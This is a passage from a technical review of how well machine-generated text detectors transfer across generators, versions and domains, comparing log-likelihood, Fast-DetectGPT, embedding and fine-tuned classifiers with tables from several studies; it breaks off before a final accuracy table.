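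A logistic regression trained on the log-likelihoods of GPT4All's essays had an F1 of 0.983 on ChatGLM's essays, compared with 0.970 for one trained on ChatGLM's own essays. The test used about 400 texts, so the gap amounts to roughly five of them. Changing the generator made no real difference.

This happened because a log-likelihood of about −3.0 separated human essays from machine essays fairly well for all six generators. The classifier's threshold therefore ended up in about the same place whichever generator supplied the training texts. In most cases, ten training texts were enough to find it.

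Log-likelihood transferred well partly because the chatbots' scores overlap so much that one chatbot's texts can stand in for another's during training. The same overlap makes it hard to tell which chatbot wrote a text. When the classifier had to attribute each essay to a person or to one of the six chatbots, its F1 was only 0.374.

A generator can be hard to detect even with a threshold trained on its own text. In that setting, log-likelihood had an F1 of 0.97 on essays by ChatGLM and ChatGPT, 0.92 for GPT4All, 0.87 for Dolly and 0.83 for Claude, but only 0.665 for StableLM. The StableLM result is no better than flagging every text, which gives an F1 of 0.667 (precision 0.5, recall 1) if half the texts are machine-generated. StableLM often wrote much less than the prompt asked for, and average log-likelihood is less reliable over fewer words.

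The −3.0 threshold also applies only to GPT-2-medium's scores on these essays. He et al. found that the best threshold was different for stories and for news. Using another scoring model would change it too.

The accuracy of fine-tuned detectors varied more from one generator to another, although some did well on text from a generator they weren't trained on. A RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's essays had an F1 of 0.941 on Claude's, a drop of 0.034.

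### Five generators polishing academic text

Liu and colleagues got much lower results with similar classifiers. Their collection contains about 749,000 texts on science, the humanities and the social sciences. The human texts come from Wikipedia, research preprints and Project Gutenberg books. The generators were Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8×7B, Moonshot (the model behind the Kimi chatbot), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5. Each received a human text with instructions to revise it as an editor would and make it more fluent.

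Llama-2-7B computed the log-likelihoods. The training and test sets contained equal numbers of human and machine texts, so flagging everything would again give an F1 of 0.667. These are the F1 scores of a logistic regression on log-likelihood, averaged over the three subject areas:

| Training generator | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mixtral | Tested on Moonshot | Tested on GPT-4o-mini | Tested on GPT-3.5 |
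|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Mixtral | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Moonshot | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The rows are very similar, so the choice of training generator matters little. On text by Llama, Mixtral and Moonshot, classifiers trained on either GPT model even do slightly better than those trained on the matching generator. The columns differ more. Text by either GPT model is hard to detect, even for classifiers trained on that model's text.

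A classifier trained on Llama's text has an F1 of 0.77 on Llama's text and 0.63 on GPT-4o-mini's. Training on GPT-4o-mini's text instead raises the F1 on GPT-4o-mini to 0.70, which closes about half of the gap. The other half remains because log-likelihood separates GPT-4o-mini's text from human text less well.

A classifier with an F1 below 0.667 can still have learned something. A detector that catches 40% of machine texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones has an F1 of 0.53, and many users would prefer it to one that flags everything. But F1 alone doesn't show whether a detector in this range flags few texts, mostly correctly, or is poor at telling machine text from human text.

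Liu and colleagues suggest that the scoring models may fail to extract distinguishing features from the GPT models' text. The GPT models' more varied vocabulary may be one reason. In their data, distinct words made up 60% of all words in GPT-3.5's texts and 58% in GPT-4o-mini's, compared with 52% to 53% for the other three generators and 52% for people. More varied wording tends to be less predictable, which would lower the log-likelihood and make the text look more human. However, GPT-3.5's texts were shorter, and short texts repeat fewer words, so length may explain part of the difference.

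### A stronger score with a larger loss

Fast-DetectGPT detects Llama's text better than log-likelihood does, but a classifier trained on Llama's text does much worse on the GPT models. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of turning each score into a verdict, a logistic regression and the threshold with the highest F1 on the training texts. These are the F1 scores for Fast-DetectGPT, again averaged over the three subject areas:

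| Training generator | Method | Llama | Mixtral | Moonshot | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Llama | Best-F1 threshold | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Best-F1 threshold | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

On GPT-4o-mini's text, the logistic regression trained on Llama had an F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.68 for the one trained on GPT-4o-mini. The loss was largest in the humanities, where their F1 scores were 0.35 and 0.65. If the Llama-trained classifier flagged the same share of human texts in the tests on both generators, its humanities results imply that it caught 21% to 31% of GPT-4o-mini's texts, but at least 67% of Llama's.

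The accuracy is probably lost because of where the threshold sits. Llama's texts score well above human ones, so the classifier's threshold is also well above the human scores, and most of GPT-4o-mini's texts fall below it. The threshold doesn't affect the ranking of the texts, so it doesn't affect the AUROC. A lower threshold would catch more of GPT-4o-mini's texts but also flag more human ones.

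The logistic regression loses only 0.01 when trained on GPT-4o-mini and tested on Llama. The best-F1 threshold loses 0.09 in the same test, because maximising F1 on text that is hard to detect favours flagging almost everything. In an extreme case, the best-F1 threshold for Binoculars, trained on GPT-3.5's science texts, had an F1 between 0.66 and 0.68 on all five generators, about the same as flagging every text. The scores were still informative, since a logistic regression trained on them reached about 0.85 on Llama's science texts.

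### A reversed score and several scores at once

One classifier trained on average rank failed much more badly. In the humanities, a logistic regression trained on GPT-3.5's ranks had an F1 of 0.45 on GPT-3.5, 0.09 on Llama and 0.02 on Moonshot, so it must have caught at least 29% of GPT-3.5's texts and at most 2% of Moonshot's. Average rank was still of some use on Moonshot, since a classifier trained on Llama's ranks had an F1 of 0.75 there.

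A reversed weight would explain these numbers. If GPT-3.5's revisions tend to use lower-ranked words than the human originals, the classifier learns to treat unusual words as a sign of machine text, and it labels Moonshot's texts as human because their words are predictable. Liu and colleagues do not report the weights, so this is a guess, but few other explanations fit a classifier that detects a fair share of one generator's texts and almost none of another's.

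The only score classifier in these transfer tests with more than one input was a logistic regression on the four GLTR shares. Its F1 on GPT-4o-mini's text was 0.60 when trained on Llama's text and 0.69 when trained on GPT-4o-mini's. This loss of 0.09 is slightly larger than the 0.06 for log-likelihood with the same training and test generators. On Llama's text, training on GPT-4o-mini again gave a slightly higher F1 than training on Llama.

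Combinations of more varied scores could transfer less well, because they contain more information about the generator. Liu and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on five scores (log-likelihood, log-rank, entropy, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars) to identify which of the five models, or a person, had written each text. The combination had an F1 of about 0.35, compared with 0.30 or less for any single score. A classifier that can partly tell generators apart can learn a rule that suits only one of them, as in the earlier example with generators A and B. Neither He and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested such a combination on the human-or-machine task with a new generator, so the size of this risk is unknown.

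Fine-tuned detectors had the best results, but also the largest loss between two generators from the same company. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had an F1 of 0.98 on GPT-4o-mini's text when trained on that text, but only 0.55 when trained on GPT-3.5's. RoBERTa's F1 was at least 0.88 for every pairing of training and test generators, which is higher than log-likelihood's on any generator. A small transfer loss is therefore a poor reason to choose a detector whose accuracy was already low.

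### Why polished text gives different results

Classifiers that He and colleagues trained on log-likelihood scores had an F1 between 0.84 and 0.97 on ChatGPT's text, depending on the kind of writing. Liu and colleagues used the same score and the same kind of classifier on text from GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time, and got an F1 between 0.59 and 0.69. Each group trained its classifiers on text from the generator it tested them on, so the results differ even without a change of generator.

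The choice of scoring model doesn't explain the low F1 on GPT-3.5 text. Liu and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-2-medium, the scoring model He and colleagues had used, and F1 was still only 0.62 to 0.71.

The task is a more plausible explanation. A model that polishes a paragraph, unlike one that writes an essay from a prompt, keeps existing content and often much of the wording, so the result should score closer to the human original. Ebrahimi and colleagues' results on rewritten news articles are consistent with this. Subject matter may also contribute, because academic and encyclopedic prose is formulaic even when people write it.

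A smaller gap between human and machine scores also makes a change of generator more costly. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Generators C and D have the same spread as people, and D's average is always 1 higher than C's. When they write from prompts, C averages 3 and D averages 4. When they polish human text, C averages 0.5 and D averages 1.5. A logistic regression trained on equal numbers of human and machine texts puts its threshold halfway between the human average and the training generator's:

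| Task | Training generator | Test generator | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from prompts | C | C | 93% | 7% | 0.93 |
| Writing from prompts | D | C | 84% | 2% | 0.90 |
| Polishing | C | C | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Polishing | D | C | 40% | 23% | 0.49 |
| Polishing | D | D | 77% | 23% | 0.77 |
| Polishing | C | D | 89% | 40% | 0.78 |

Training on D instead of C lowers accuracy by 0.03 on text written from prompts and by 0.11 on polished text, although the two generators are equally far apart in both tasks. A small shift in the threshold reclassifies many texts when human and machine scores overlap, but even a larger one reclassifies few when the scores are far apart.

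In the last two rows, the classifier has a higher F1 on D when trained on C than when trained on D itself. C is harder to detect, so training on it lowers the threshold. This raises the F1 on D from 0.77 to 0.78, but it also raises the share of human texts flagged from 23% to 40%. The same effect could explain why classifiers trained on GPT text did slightly better on Llama, Mixtral and Moonshot. If so, they also flagged more human texts, which can't be seen from F1 alone.

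### The same classifiers on sentence embeddings

Baidya and colleagues tested a change of generator with logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest, but the inputs were sentence embeddings, not detector scores. A small language model turned each text into 384 numbers. Five models (TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B) each answered 200 questions from the HC3 collection. Every classifier was then trained on one model's answers and tested on each model's, which gives a table of 25 results per classifier. Baidya and colleagues report a selection of them:

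| Classifier | Training generator | Test generator | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | TinyLlama | TinyLlama | 0.976 |
| SVM | TinyLlama | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.844 |
| SVM | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-13B | 0.992 |
| SVM | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 |
| SVM | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.941 |
| Random forest | TinyLlama | TinyLlama | 1.000 |
| Random forest | TinyLlama | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.812 |
| Random forest | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.755 |
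| Logistic regression | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.760 |
| Logistic regression | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 |

With 384 inputs, a new training generator can change the whole ranking of the texts, so moving the threshold can't undo these losses.

The random forest's result of 1.000 may be too high. Baidya and colleagues describe splitting the human texts into training and test sets, but they don't describe doing the same for the machine texts. If the same machine-written answers appeared in both sets, a random forest would classify them correctly because it had been trained on them. The other same-generator results could be too high for the same reason.

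Tests on another generator's answers avoid this problem because the classifier has not seen those answers. Their results, between 0.755 and 0.941, are therefore more reliable than the size of the drops. The results could still be too high if all five models answered the same questions, since embeddings represent a text's topic as well as its style.

The choice of classifier matters more here than in Ong and Quek's experiments. Trained on text from Llama-2-13B and tested on text from Llama-3.1-8B, the SVM scored 0.818 and logistic regression scored 0.760. Across all pairings of different generators, the SVM scored between 0.818 and 0.941.

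Baidya and colleagues also fine-tuned detectors on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on text from the same five models. On questions from HC3, RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993 for every model. DistilBERT lost 0.085 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the hardest model to detect overall. To see whether such losses were predictable, they measured how far each model's texts lay from ChatGPT's in the internal representation of another language model. The two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT but caused the largest losses, the opposite of what they expected. Most of the correlations between distance and loss were too weak to be statistically significant, so neither a large nor a small distance reliably predicts a large loss.

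### New versions of the same model

The available comparisons suggest that replacing a model with a new version matters less for a single score than for detectors with many inputs.

Liu and colleagues tested classifiers on text from GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model than GPT-3.5. Training on GPT-3.5 text instead of GPT-4o-mini text lowered the F1 of logistic regression from 0.70 to 0.69 with log-likelihood scores and from 0.68 to 0.63 with Fast-DetectGPT scores. It lowered DistilBERT's F1 from 0.98 to 0.55. When they tested on GPT-3.5 text, training on GPT-4o-mini text instead did not lower the F1 with Fast-DetectGPT scores, but it lowered DistilBERT's from 0.97 to 0.68.

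In Gao and colleagues' experiments on imitated blog posts, each of the four untrained scores also performed similarly on text from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, with AUROCs differing by at most 0.05. A classifier trained on one of these scores would probably work about as well on either version, although a similar AUROC doesn't guarantee that the same threshold suits both.

With embeddings as input, changing the generator from Llama-2-13B to Llama-3.1-8B was one of the most damaging changes that Baidya and colleagues report, even though both are Llama models. The SVM fell from 0.992 to 0.818. The two models differ in size as well as version, so the new version may not be the only cause. A change of size alone seems to matter less within the Qwen2.5 family, where an SVM trained on the larger model's text had an AUROC of 0.941 on the smaller model's text.

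### GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro

The tests by He and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues used generators from 2024 or earlier. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues tested newer ones in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), but they trained their classifiers on linguistic features instead of detector scores. They started with 38 features, such as the number of paragraphs, the variety of parts of speech and how well a text compresses, and kept the 30 most useful for each of two training collections. Their results show how well standard classifiers detect text from newer generators, but not how well log-likelihood or Fast-DetectGPT would work on the same texts.

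One collection came from the PAN 2025 competition described earlier, and the other from a competition at the COLING 2025 conference. An SVM did best on PAN and a random forest on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues then collected texts from three models released after both collections were complete. The table shows the share of machine texts that each classifier missed:

| Machine texts | SVM trained on PAN | Random forest trained on COLING |
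|---|---|---|
| Test texts from the same collection | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (761 texts) | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (1,049 texts) | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (228 texts) | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The SVM missed GPT-5.2's texts at more than ten times the rate it missed machine texts in its own collection. With 761 texts, chance can't explain a difference that large. But the SVM missed only eight of DeepSeek's texts and one of Gemini's.

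The random forest flags most texts, whether human or machine-generated, which is why it appears to do well on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. In a sample of 10,000 texts from COLING, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74%. Its F1 on that collection was still about 0.80, but flagging every text would have given 0.77, because 63% of the sampled texts were machine-generated. The SVM's rates of missed machine-generated text are far more informative, because it wrongly flagged only 6% of human texts in its own collection.

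The random forest's result on Gemini is worse than it looks for the same reason. It classified 26% of the human texts in the COLING sample as human, and 18% of Gemini's texts. If it would classify human texts on Gemini's topics as human at a similar rate, it can barely distinguish Gemini's texts from human ones. Pudasaini and colleagues did not include human texts in the tests on new generators, so they could not measure that rate directly.

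Formatting may account for some of these differences. The number of paragraphs was the random forest's most important feature, and the forest tended to classify single-paragraph texts as machine-generated. The machine texts it missed in the COLING sample averaged 13.2 paragraphs, compared with 5.4 for those it caught. Text from a generator that divides its answers into many short paragraphs could therefore escape detection even if the prose is no more like a person's. Changing only the prompt could have the same effect.

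## Is the generator to blame, or a change of topic and style?

A new generator and a change of topic or style can each lower a classifier's accuracy, and many tests change both at once. A team might train a classifier on ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions, then find it less accurate on another model's answers to a different set. The drop could come from the new generator, the new questions, or the different people who wrote the human texts. Tests that change one thing at a time suggest that the cause depends on the detector.

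### Two collections that differ in several ways

Baidya and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on two collections, HC3 and ELI5. ChatGPT wrote the machine answers in HC3. ELI5 has questions and human answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, plus answers by Mistral-7B. The researchers describe HC3 as formal and varied and ELI5 as conversational, but 69% of HC3's questions come from the same forum, so the topics overlap considerably. The machine answers differ in length limits as well as generator, because Mistral could write at most 150 tokens per answer.

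The smaller set of inputs has 22 features of style and length, and the larger set of more than 60 adds sentence perplexities, among others. XGBoost builds boosted decision trees, as LightGBM does. These are the AUROCs:

| Inputs | Classifier | HC3, trained on HC3 | HC3, trained on ELI5 | ELI5, trained on ELI5 | ELI5, trained on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 features | Logistic regression | 0.888 | 0.743 | 0.845 | 0.741 |
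| 22 features | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.634 | 0.962 | 0.783 |
| 22 features | SVM | 0.799 | 0.599 | 0.792 | 0.693 |
| Over 60 features | Logistic regression | 0.972 | 0.735 | 0.945 | 0.673 |
| Over 60 features | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.885 | 0.993 | 0.856 |
| Over 60 features | XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.997 | 0.863 |

With 22 features, the random forest is the best classifier when tested on the collection it was trained on, but it loses the most when tested on the other. Its AUROC on HC3 falls from 0.977 to 0.634 when the training texts come from ELI5, below the score for logistic regression. The forest probably learned detailed patterns that hold in only one collection. The SVM is weak everywhere, which is odd because an SVM with an RBF kernel usually does at least as well as logistic regression on data similar to its training set. Poorly scaled inputs could cause this, although Baidya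 and colleagues report standardising them.

The larger set of inputs greatly improves the random forest's results on the collection it wasn't trained on. Baidya and colleagues attribute this to the variation in perplexity between sentences, because people mix predictable and surprising sentences more than ChatGPT and Mistral do. This explanation is plausible, but they added about 40 features at once, gave the forest more and deeper trees, and report no test of that feature alone. When logistic regression was trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, adding the same features lowered its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.673.

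GPT-2 perplexity, a single score that needs no training on labelled texts, did better than any of these classifiers did on an unfamiliar collection, with an AUROC of 0.910 on HC3 and 0.907 on ELI5. The median perplexity of human texts barely changed between collections, from 44 in HC3 to 40 in ELI5, but the machine median differed considerably, at 11 for ChatGPT in HC3 and 18 for Mistral in ELI5. A threshold midway between the human and machine medians on a logarithmic scale would be 22 for HC3 and 27 for ELI5. The HC3 threshold would still catch more than half of Mistral's texts, because their median is below 22.

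### Did the human texts or the machine texts change?

A new generator can't change the share of human texts that a fixed classifier flags. If a detector rates human texts very differently on a new collection, the cause must be the human texts themselves. Baidya and colleagues report the average machine probability that each detector gave to each kind of text:

| Detector | Trained on | Human texts, same collection | Human texts, other collection | Machine texts, same collection | Machine texts, other collection |
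|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | HC3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | HC3 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression, over 60 features | HC3 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| XGBoost, over 60 features | HC3 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Random forest, over 60 features | ELI5 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

DeBERTa, a relative of BERT and RoBERTa, classifies most human answers in ELI5 as machine-generated. Mistral can't be the cause, since people wrote these answers. RoBERTa has the same problem to a lesser degree.

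XGBoost and the random forest have the opposite problem. Their averages for human texts hardly change, while those for machine texts fall by about half. The new generator is the more likely cause here, though the different questions and the 150-token limit also affect the machine texts. Logistic regression has both problems.

### Wrong rankings and wrong thresholds

Trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.876, so it usually ranked a machine text above a human one. But its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.573. Half the test texts were human and it caught nearly all the machine texts, so it must have flagged about 85% of the human ones as machine-written, which means the threshold was far too low.

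A new threshold can repair this kind of failure, but it can't reorder the texts. If the log-odds of human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width, the highest accuracy that any threshold can reach is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bell curves are an assumption, so the last column below is only a rough guide.

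| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Best accuracy with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | HC3 | ELI5 | 0.876 | 57% | about 79% |
| Random forest, over 60 features | ELI5 | HC3 | 0.885 | 66% | about 80% |
| Logistic regression, over 60 features | HC3 | ELI5 | 0.673 | 63% | about 62% |

DeBERTa needs a higher threshold, and the random forest needs a lower one. Logistic regression is already about as accurate as its ranking of the texts allows, so it needs better inputs or different training texts.

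A threshold set on human texts from the new domain would stop DeBERTa from flagging most human writers, but it would not make it a strong detector. Under the same bell-curve assumption, with an AUROC of 0.876, DeBERTa would catch only about 24% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

DeBERTa's new threshold would have to lie extremely close to 1, where small numerical errors matter. In a later test with 200 human and 200 machine texts from ELI5, Baidya and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.525 for the same detector. Tied scores may explain much of the difference. If rounding gave 85% of the human texts the same score as all the machine texts, the AUROC would be about 0.57 even if the unrounded scores separated the two groups perfectly. The same calculation gives 0.88 for HC3, where DeBERTa's average score for human texts was 0.23, and the small test on HC3 found 0.885. Ranking by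 log-odds instead of probabilities would avoid such ties.

### Tests that change one thing at a time

The five models that Baidya and colleagues used to test detectors fine-tuned on HC3 also answered questions from ELI5. RoBERTa's AUROC, which was at least 0.976 when only the generator changed, fell to 0.858 on Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to ELI5 questions. BERT's results are less one-sided:

| Generator | BERT's AUROC, HC3 questions | BERT's AUROC, ELI5 questions |
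|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.917 | 0.876 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.969 | 0.973 |

Baidya and colleagues conclude that domain is the main obstacle, but for BERT the choice of generator matters at least as much as the choice of questions. BERT even did worse on Qwen's answers to HC3 questions than on Mistral's answers to ELI5 questions (0.949), where both the generator and the questions were new. The strongest evidence for their conclusion is that DeBERTa scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on ELI5 whichever model wrote the answers, though tied scores may have contributed to this result.

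Wang and colleagues tested new generators and new domains separately, and found that which change hurt accuracy more depended on the detector. When they kept the domain fixed and varied the generators, RoBERTa averaged 95.9% accuracy on research abstracts and 99.4% on Wikipedia. When they kept the generator fixed, trained RoBERTa on Wikipedia and tested it on Reddit, its accuracy on text by OpenAI's davinci-003 was close to guessing. ELECTRA, another fine-tuned model, reached 87.9% in that test, but averaged only 72.5% and 76.6% in the tests with different generators.

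The logistic regression on GLTR features had no such obvious weakness. It averaged 84.0% on abstracts and 80.7% on Wikipedia across generators, and was among the better detectors on new domains. Detectors trained on academic writing did poorly in other domains, while those trained on Reddit answers usually did best.

The effect of a new generator also depends on which one it is. Detectors trained on text from Cohere's model did about as well on ChatGPT's text, and vice versa. When either the training or the test texts came from BLOOMz, accuracy was usually 50% or lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that BLOOMz's text is different because its developers fine-tuned it mainly on data for standard language-processing tasks.

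Untrained scores work less well on texts from newer generators, even when the domains and prompts stay the same. In *Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues (2026) used the RAID benchmark's prompt templates to collect new texts in its eight domains. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.96 on GPT-3.5's texts, 0.79 on GPT-4's and 0.63 on GPT-5.4's. They argue that instruction-tuned models used to produce likely words too often, and that newer ones do so less.

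Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, built a collection of texts to separate these causes. Seven models wrote the texts in four domains with six kinds of prompt, so a test can vary one of these and keep the other two fixed. Fine-tuned detectors were nearly perfect under familiar conditions and performed substantially worse under new ones.

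To explain the losses, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features. For each, they took the difference between human and machine texts in the training data and subtracted the same difference in the test data. Shifts in some features, such as the use of the passive voice, had correlations above 0.7 with accuracy in particular settings, but no feature explained the losses in every setting. The method also misses any feature whose shift lowers accuracy equally in both directions, because swapping the training and test conditions reverses the sign of the shift and the correlation comes out as zero.

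### Are more distant generators harder to detect?

In Baidya and colleagues' tests, detection performance fell most on text from the two generators closest to ChatGPT, the training generator, although a detector might be expected to do worse on text less like its training data. To measure how close each generator was to ChatGPT, they passed the texts through DeBERTa, reduced its internal representation of each text to 64 numbers, fitted a multivariate bell curve to each generator's texts and compared each curve with ChatGPT's.

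Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of two lists, would be positive if greater distances went with greater losses. All the correlations were negative:

| Distance measure | HC3 questions | ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | −0.30 (p = 0.15) | −0.44 (p = 0.03) |
| Wasserstein-2 distance | −0.37 (p = 0.07) | −0.32 (p = 0.12) |
| Fréchet distance | −0.37 (p = 0.07) | −0.32 (p = 0.12) |

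Only one of the six correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The reported Fréchet distances are the squares of the Wasserstein distances, so they rank the models the same way and add no information. Each correlation uses 25 detector-generator pairs, but the five generators give only five distinct distances, and the p-values assume that the pairs are independent.

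Baidya and colleagues suggest that detectors confuse text that lies close to ChatGPT's. This is hard to accept, because a detector trained to flag ChatGPT's text should also flag similar text. The direction in which a generator's text differs from ChatGPT's is a simpler explanation. In the earlier two-score example, the generator averaging 3 and 1 is further from A than the one averaging 1.5 and 1.5, but the rule trained on A detects the first generator better because its scores differ from A's in a direction away from human writing. Distance from ChatGPT alone can't distinguish these cases.

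### How a change of topic can hide a difference

Average log-likelihood depends on how predictable the words are in their contexts, as well as on whether a human or a machine wrote the text. The next word in a poem is usually harder to predict than the next word in a chemistry textbook. Kempton and colleagues argue that averaging over such different contexts can hide the difference between human and machine text, as in Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

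Suppose some contexts are predictable, such as the middle of a stock phrase, and others are open, such as the start of a sentence. These are invented average log-likelihoods:

| Context | Human words | Machine words |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Open | −4.0 | −3.5 |

Suppose human words score −2 on average in predictable contexts and −4 in unpredictable ones, and machine words score 0.5 higher in each. If 60% of contexts are predictable in human text but only 30% in machine text, the overall averages are −2.8 for human text and −2.9 for machine text, so machine text scores lower overall. If the share is 60% in both texts, the machine average is −2.3, which is 0.5 above the human average. A new topic that changes these shares could weaken or reverse the difference in scores even if the generator chose words in the same way within each context.

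Kempton and colleagues looked for this in real text by sorting contexts into 50 groups based on the scoring model's internal representation of each context. Overall, GPT-5.4's words had a slightly higher average log-likelihood than human words (−3.05 versus −3.22). The difference was much bigger in the largest group (−1.18 versus −1.78), but it was reversed in three of the ten largest groups. Because the direction varies between groups, this isn't strictly Simpson's paradox, and Kempton and colleagues say they use the name loosely.

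Their remedy is to judge each token's score against what is normal for its context. A small neural network receives 25 numbers summarising the scoring model's internal state and the probabilities of the five likeliest next tokens. From these it predicts a bell curve for the score in human text, and a second network does the same for machine text. With the sign chosen so that higher values indicate machine text, the new score is

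$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(g_i \mid Z_i, \text{machine})}{p(g_i \mid Z_i, \text{human})}$$

where $g_i$ is the original score of token $i$ and $Z_i$ describes its context. In the invented example, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout, a word with a log-likelihood of −2 contributes −0.125 in a predictable context and +0.875 in an open one. The same value is weak evidence of a human writer in one place and stronger evidence of a machine in the other.

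On the first 200 tokens of GPT-5.4's texts, this raised the AUROC of log-likelihood from 0.56 to 0.92 and the share of machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate from 6% to 33%. On each of six sets of machine texts, it improved all five scores that Kempton and colleagues tried. Some of the gain may come simply from training on the target generator's text, which the original scores don't use. DALD, which adapts the scoring model to such text before applying Fast-DetectGPT, reached an AUROC of 0.89 with the same training texts.

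The calibrated scores are also sensitive to domain. Kempton and colleagues trained on seven of RAID's domains and tested on the eighth, with the same generator. For log-likelihood on GPT-5.4's texts, the average AUROC was 0.96 on the training domains and 0.84 on the one left out, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between domains. The calibrated score still did much better on average than the uncalibrated one, but it must have lost most of its advantage in some domains.

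## Does training on text from many generators solve the problem?

Training on text from many generators makes a classifier much more reliable on those generators and their close relatives, but the classifier can still fail completely on an unrelated one. It is also usually worse on each generator than a classifier trained on that generator alone, because it has to use one rule for all of them.

### Pooling in the two-score example

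In the two-score example, the ideal linear rule for generator A has an AUROC of 0.94 on A and 0.50 on B. Suppose half of the machine texts in the training data now come from A and half from B. A averages 2 and 1 on the two scores and B averages 1 and 2, so logistic regression gives both scores the same weight. Its AUROC is 0.87 on each generator, the same AUROC as the untrained mean of the two scores.

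A more flexible classifier can do better by learning both ideal rules and using whichever gives the higher log-odds for a text. It then flags texts that resemble either A's or B's:

| Rule | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | Caught from A at a 1% false positive rate | Caught from B at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal linear rule for A | 0.94 | 0.50 | 46% | 1% |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.87 | 0.87 | 23% | 23% |
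| Higher of the two ideal rules | 0.91 | 0.91 | 37% | 37% |

With enough training texts, a random forest or an SVM with an RBF kernel can approximate the rule in the last row, but a single weighted sum can't.

A flexible classifier helps most when generators' scores fall on opposite sides of human scores, as Qwen's and GPT-4o's blog posts did on LRR. Suppose a score averages 0 for people, 2 for one generator and −2 for another, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group. Logistic regression trained on equal numbers of texts from both generators learns a weight of zero and does no better than guessing. A forest that flags both extremes can reach an AUROC of about 0.86.

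The same flexibility can make detection worse on a new generator. If a third generator averages 1.5 on both scores in the two-score example, equal weights give an AUROC of 0.87, while taking the higher output of the two ideal rules gives 0.83. The flexible rule gives high values to texts that score like A's or B's, and the new texts' scores fall between the two.

### Thirteen generators

Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested pooling with 13 generators, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. These models are old now, but few studies have compared so many training sets so directly. Each generator received the first 20 tokens of news articles, film reviews and Wikipedia entries and continued them to about 120 tokens. The team fine-tuned a separate detector for each generator, using a model called ELECTRA, and tested it on all 13. They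 measured the loss from training on generator $M$ instead of generator $N$ as

$$\text{Gap}_N(D_M) = \text{Acc}_N(D_N) - \text{Acc}_N(D_M)$$

where $D_M$ is the detector trained on $M$ and $\text{Acc}_N$ is its accuracy on human texts and texts by $N$.

Detectors trained on a smaller model's text usually worked on text from a larger version of that model. On news, the detector for LLaMA-7B was 1.1 percentage points more accurate on LLaMA-13B's text than that model's own detector, and the detector for GPT-3 lost only 3.6 points on GPT-4. But no detector worked on all 13 generators, and those trained on other model families did poorly on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

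Pu and colleagues then compared a majority vote of the 13 detectors with single detectors trained on pooled data. These are the accuracies on news:

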